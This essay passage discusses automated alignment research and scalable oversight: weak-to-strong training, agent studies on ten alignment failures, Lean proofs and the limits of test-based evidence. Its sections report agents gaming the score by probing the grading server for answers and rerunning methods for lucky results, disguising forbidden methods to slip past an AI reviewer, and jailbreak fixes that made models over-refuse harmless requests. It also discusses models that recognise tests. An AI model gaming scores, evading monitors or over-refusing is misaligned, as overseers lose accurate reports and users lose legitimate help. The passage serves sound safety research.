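Machine learning experts often disagree about which papers to accept. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and repeating the process would have led to the rejection of about half of the accepted papers. These figures imply that each committee accepted roughly a quarter of the papers. Two committees choosing a quarter at random would have disagreed on 37.5 percent of the decisions, so the real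 committees did better than chance, but not by much.

Conference reviewers are often short of time, and they judge papers on interest as well as soundness. Experts who spent weeks on a few papers might agree more. The figures also cover machine learning in general, where most papers report experiments. Agreement about conceptual alignment research could easily be lower, since people such as Yudkowsky and Christiano have long disagreed about its basic questions.

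Even complete agreement wouldn't prove the experts right. Physicists once believed in the aether, for example. If the experts shared a false assumption, an oversight method that led non-experts to accept it too would get a perfect score.

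## How far checkable research problems carry

Researchers can score attempts at some alignment problems without relying on expert judgment, and in 2026 AI agents made quick progress on several of these problems. Carlsmith's plan to automate testable research first would start with problems like these. Whether it gets further depends on how much overseers can infer from success on them about work that nobody can score, such as the honesty paper's claim about a stronger model.

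### Weak-to-strong training

One of these problems reproduces the overseer's own position on a small scale. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, studies how people could supervise an AI much smarter than they are. It uses a small language model in place of the person and a larger one in place of the AI.

They trained the small model on correct answers to some task and had it label new examples, which it did with many mistakes. They then trained the large model on these faulty labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between the small model and this ceiling that the large model covers when it learns only from the faulty labels:

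$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the small model gets 60 percent of the answers right, the ceiling is 90 percent, and the large model gets 81 percent after learning from the small one. The PGR is then $(81-60)/(90-60) = 0.7$, so the large model has recovered 70 percent of the gap. If it had copied all the small model's mistakes, it would have scored 60 percent, for a PGR of 0.

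Large models almost always did better than their teachers, but how much better varied widely. On 22 common language tasks, the largest models often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, recovery ranged from almost nothing to more than 40 percent. When the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, they usually recovered only about 10 percent. This last task is the most like an overseer's because it requires judging the quality of an answer.

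Burns and colleagues also tested having each model supervise one only slightly larger than itself, which is the idea behind many plans for automated alignment. This helped considerably with chess puzzles. In preliminary experiments, it helped a little with the language tasks and not at all with preferences.

They warn that the real problem may be harder than their experiment. Today's large models may not be good at imitating a small model's mistakes, but future models will probably know very well what mistakes people make, so they could more easily learn to repeat them. Today's models have also read a lot of text by people who do these tasks well. Future models won't have read similar examples of superhuman work, so what they know may be harder to bring out.

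Researchers need correct answers to calculate PGR, both to train the comparison model and to score the test. They can use PGR to compare training methods on tasks they already know how to judge, but they have to assume that the best method on those tasks will also be best on tasks they don't know how to judge.

### Nine agents and one score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents looked for ways to train a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on labels from a model with half a billion. The main task was again to predict which chatbot replies people prefer.

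Each agent worked in its own isolated computing environment and started from a different, deliberately vague research direction. The agents shared their findings on a forum. They didn't have the correct answers, but they could send predictions to a separate server as often as they liked, and it returned the PGR.

Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112 hours, so the agents may have done better partly because they worked more hours. But being able to buy that much work at about $22 an hour is also what makes automation attractive.

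In one method, which reached 0.78, an agent compared the small model's labels with the large model's own preferences before training. It used this comparison to estimate which labels were likely to be wrong, corrected them, and trained the large model on the corrected labels. Wen and colleagues say they could understand and verify the agents' methods far faster than they could have invented them. This supports Leike's view of research judgement, at least for methods that come with a score. Wen and colleagues expect that if developers reward agents only for results, some methods will be hard to verify.

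They then applied two of the methods to new tasks, checking mathematical answers and computer programs. They adjusted the settings but not the methods. The best method worked on both tasks. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programs, because it relied on what the large model could do before training, and the model was much worse at judging programs.

When Wen and colleagues tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the score by only half a point, which could easily be chance. They suspect that they didn't draw out the model's preferences well enough and that a better technique might succeed. But they also observe that the agents tend to develop ideas that exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

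### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise the PGR without making progress on weak supervision. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. On the programming task, agents worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which models tended to be right. They also wrote tests and ran the programs, which gave them the answers without help from either model.

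Other tricks exploited the scoring. An agent could train the same method many times from different random starting points and keep the luckiest result. It could also change a single prediction and see whether the PGR went up. On a test with 1,000 questions and a gap of 30 percentage points, correcting one answer raises the PGR by about 0.003, so the server's reply reveals the answer. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about.

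Wen and colleagues had worked hard to make the tasks resistant to cheating, but none of them predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around 10 in hundreds of hours. Some shortcuts passed a test on data from a different source, presumably because the new data had the same regularities.

Overseers therefore have to read the method as well as check the score, even when the score comes from correct answers. Reading would probably have been enough here, because anyone who learns that an agent ran the programs will see that it bypassed the problem. It would be harder to notice that a method works only because of an unknown regularity in the data.

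### Ten alignment failures

PGR measures progress on one research problem. Anthropic's next study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), covered ten alignment failures, which are closer to what developers want to fix in a model, and compared AI agents with human researchers. It extended the kind of work described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), in which an agent reduced measured rates of sycophancy and other safety failures. The August study also goes by the narrower title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

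The ten failures were:

- sycophancy
- giving in to jailbreaks, which are harmful requests in disguise
- obeying instructions hidden in data (prompt injection)
- power seeking
- deception
- making claims that a given source doesn't support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

One way to test for deception is to check whether a model that correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital still does so after a user offers it a tip for an answer the user would like better.

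Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods for training a small open model, and each method got about half an hour of training on one chip. Before training started, the agent had to write a short paper describing the method, which it couldn't change once it saw the result. An AI monitor read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

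The agents tried to raise their scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure. For a benchmark $b$, the score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method covered:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A method that raises a model from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75 percent of the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies $k$ results together and takes the $k$-th root. A method that closes 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores 0 overall, although its ordinary average is 60 percent. The agents therefore couldn't succeed by improving only the easy benchmarks.

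A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. This check could detect a collapse but might miss a drop of around 10 points. With the winning method, instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, though each drop was within the margin of error.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. The winning methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool in which one AI invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and another rates what the model does.

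### The comparison with human researchers

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat it. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

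Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the researchers submitted their ideas without a chance to improve them, while the agents saw their results and tried again, about 150 times for each failure. The agents' reported score is also the highest of those 150, so it is partly luck. Suppose 150 methods would all close exactly 50 percent of the gap if measured perfectly, but random error typically shifts each measurement by 5 points. The highest measurement would then be about 63 percent.

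Anthropic reports in its summary that, on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans closed 20 percent. Both figures are averages, the first of the final results from several agent runs and the second of six human proposals. Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one, so the best human proposal did much better than the human average.

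The agents did equally well whether they started from a human idea or chose their own. But people still chose the failures, the benchmarks and the rules. Chen and colleagues propose that people set the measures, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods. Under that arrangement, the overseer needs to judge the measures as well as each piece of research that uses them.

Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases. Most of these agents reran the same method to try to get a better score. In eight cases, an agent tried to get a forbidden plan past the AI reviewer by disguising it. One planned to defend training data modelled on a benchmark as "a generic pressure pattern". None of the disguised methods reached the top three.

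The disguises are a small example of single-step reward hacking. Chen and colleagues found them partly by reading the agents' written reasoning. Anthropic warns that this method may not work with future models, because they might not write down their intentions.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Benchmarks can be noisy, and agents can exploit them. Formal proof is a much stricter check. In a language such as Lean, mathematicians write their definitions, the statement of a theorem and every step of its proof in a form that a computer can verify, and the program rejects any step that doesn't follow.

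This matters most when AI produces more than people can read. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, and OpenAI acknowledged that results without a formal proof could contain errors. A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports. By then, about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version.

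For the remaining results, specialists have to check the reasoning. OpenAI said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which covers ten research-level problems, that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

A Lean proof can still have gaps, because its writer can mark a step with the word "sorry" and leave it unproved. Quartz (2026) reports that the formal proofs of ten results that OpenAI released in August had no such gaps. When a complete proof passes the check, readers can be almost certain that the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions. This makes $u$ practically zero in the earlier formula for the sound share of approved papers, so almost every approved proof is valid even if the AI failed at thousands of others.

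But the program can't tell whether the formal statement means what its readers think it means. Suppose an AI proves that a model gives truthful answers to every question in a set $Q$:

$$\forall x \in Q:\quad \text{answer}(x) = \text{belief}(x)$$

If a mistake in the definition leaves $Q$ empty, the theorem is true of every model, including a dishonest one. If the AI has defined "belief" as whatever the model says when it isn't under pressure, the theorem covers only models that change their answers under pressure. Lean would accept both proofs without indicating that neither is useful for judging honesty.

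In established mathematics this danger is fairly small, because the definitions have been in use for decades and many experts know them well. Techno-Science points out that even there, a formal proof doesn't establish that a result is new or important. Alignment researchers haven't yet agreed on definitions of honesty or scheming. If an AI were rewarded for every proof Lean accepted and could also write the definitions, it would do best by choosing ones that made the theorem easy to prove.

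An approval limit could help with this. The overseer would approve the definitions and the statement before the AI looks for a proof, and would not reward it for choosing ones that later turned out to be easy to prove. The AI could then search for the proof by any method, including ones the overseer can't follow, because Lean would check the result. This may be the most favourable case for approval-bounded AI, since the overseer has to understand only the statement. But the overseer would still face the conceptual question of whether the statement is the right one.

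### A theorem about weak supervision

Theorems about weak-to-strong training show where a proof stops being helpful. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) studies how much a strong model can improve on a weak teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, this improvement is at least as large as the strong model's disagreement with the teacher.

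The simplest version needs only some geometry. Let $f$ be the correct answers, $w$ the weak teacher's answers and $s$ the answers of the strong model after training. Let $d$ be the average squared difference between two sets of answers, and let $F$ be the set of all the answering rules that the strong model could learn. The result requires three assumptions:

- $F$ contains the correct rule $f$.
- Any mixture of two rules in $F$ is also in $F$.
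- Training finds the rule in $F$ that is closest to the teacher's answers.

Because $s$ is the closest point in $F$ to $w$, the lines from $s$ to $w$ and from $s$ to $f$ meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from $w$ to $f$ is then at least the sum of the other two:

$$d(w,f) \ge d(w,s) + d(s,f) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d(s,f) \le d(w,f) - d(w,s)$$

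If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the strong model disagrees with it by 0.05, the strong model's error is at most 0.15.

A computer could easily verify this proof, but an overseer who wanted to rely on it would still have to decide whether a real language model meets the three assumptions and whether average error is what matters. If the answers are all yes or no, coded as 1 and 0, an average error of 0.01 could mean that the model is wrong about one question in a hundred, and the ones it gets wrong could be those about its own intentions.

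The theorem still holds but promises no improvement if the strong model can imitate the teacher perfectly, mistakes included, because then $s = w$ and the disagreement is 0. Burns and colleagues feared that future models might be able to copy human errors in this way. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also warns against training a strong model too long on weak labels, because the model begins to fit the mistakes in them. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports higher PGRs from improving the labels and the choice of questions.

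The proof about prover-estimator debate has a similar limit. It assumes that true claims have stable arguments, and people have to judge whether this holds for claims in alignment research.

### What carried over to other tests

Experiments can test some of these judgements by measuring whether success on one task carries over to another. Chen and colleagues had agents work on prompt injection with a single benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0 percent of the gap on a second benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9 percent on a third, neither of which the agents had seen.

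Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, giving each of three teams a different benchmark. All the teams improved on their own benchmark. When the researchers tried each team's best method on the three refusal tests that the team hadn't used, the average change was close to zero. Many methods raised their scores by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. In the most extreme cases, the model answered only 6 percent of harmless requests.

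These failures make the successes in the main study more convincing. Methods that only fit one benchmark tend to fail elsewhere. The winning methods, which the agents developed on several benchmarks, also improved the Petri ratings and scores on a hidden benchmark, so they probably changed the models' general behavior.

Higher scores didn't always mean safer behaviour, though. For two failures, Chen and colleagues tested methods from different places in the ranking with Petri, which rates behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10.

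| Method's place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Better than 10 percent | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Best | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Most of the improvement in safety came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking. From the middle to the top, benchmark scores kept rising, but safety improved little or not at all. Chen and colleagues had only four methods for each failure, so they can't tell whether progress stops or only slows down. In another run, they made agents propose more unusual methods for reducing sycophancy. The winning method scored higher on the benchmark than the winner from the ordinary run, but in the Petri conversations it was barely better than no training.

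In the experiment closest to the plan for aligning successive generations, Claude Sonnet 5 was given the task of fixing all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. That early version had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap with only about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72 percent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

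This is good evidence that a weaker model can do useful alignment work on a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 used Petri ratings to improve its methods, and the 65 percent figure also comes from Petri, so this experiment lacks the independent test that the main study had. The two models were also close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index by the research group Epoch AI. The claim in the honesty paper is about a much larger difference in capability.

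### From scored problems to open-ended research

All these experiments moved from one task that researchers could score to another, so they provide little evidence about open-ended research. The evidence that does exist isn't encouraging. Claude Opus 4.8 beat the human ideas in Chen and colleagues' study, but agents running on it also wrote the two papers that the reviewers for Kirgis and colleagues rejected. This suggests that an AI can be very good at raising a score but bad at interpreting its results, though two papers are too few to settle the question.

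Wen and colleagues hope that weak-to-strong training will itself extend progress on checkable problems to open-ended research. If researchers found a general solution, they could train a capable model on people's imperfect judgements of open-ended research and still bring out the model's own ability to recognise good research. This would be a major advance, because overseers wouldn't have to judge research as well as the AI does. The failure to improve Sonnet 4 suggests that nobody has a general solution yet.

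It would also be hard to recognise a training method that works for judging alignment papers. Even if a method had a PGR of 0.97 on preferences, mathematics and programs, researchers would need to know which alignment papers are sound to find out whether it works on them too. Bowkis and colleagues raise the same problem about training on checkable tasks in general.

### Why a good score can't validate the test

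The difficulty can be stated exactly for the honesty paper. Suppose its training method makes models either honest ($H$) or merely good at recognising tests ($R$). After seeing the test results $D$, an overseer should compare the two possibilities as follows:

$$\frac{P(H \mid D)}{P(R \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid H)}{P(D \mid R)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(R)}$$

An honest model would pass the tests, and so would a model that recognises them and behaves well during them. If both would almost certainly pass, the first fraction on the right is about 1, so a pass shouldn't change how likely the overseer thinks honesty is relative to test recognition. Higher scores or more tests of a similar kind don't change this.

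A hidden benchmark helps with a different problem, that the method may only fit the benchmarks on which the agents developed it. Suppose a method that really changes behaviour has a 90 percent chance of passing the hidden benchmark, and one that only fits the known benchmarks has a 10 percent chance. A pass then multiplies the odds that the method really changes behaviour, rather than only fitting the known benchmarks, by nine. But a model that recognises tests would probably recognise the hidden one too.

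In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made a model more aware of being tested, as rated by an AI judge that read the test conversations. This check could catch some models that recognise tests, but it would miss any that gave no sign of it.

To get better evidence, researchers need an experiment in which an honest model and a model that recognises tests would probably behave differently. They could train a model to behave badly except when it recognises a test, then check whether their tests expose it. This would show how well the tests detect that kind of dishonesty, though a model that became dishonest by itself might hide it differently.

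Developers could also keep a record of how well results carry over to stronger models. Before training each new model, they would have their AI researchers predict from experiments on weaker models whether a method will work on it, and then check. If $n$ predictions out of $n$ have come true, a simple rule due to the mathematician Laplace estimates the chance that the next will too:

$$P(\text{next success}) = \frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

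The rule assumes that every success rate was equally likely at the start and that the next case is like the earlier ones. After ten successes, it gives the next case about a 92 percent chance of success, and it takes 98 successes to reach 99 percent. Developers don't train nearly that many generations of models, although they could test several methods on each. They would also have to check every prediction with the honesty tests they already have. If a model had learned to recognise those tests, the record could be perfect and still be no evidence that the model is honest.
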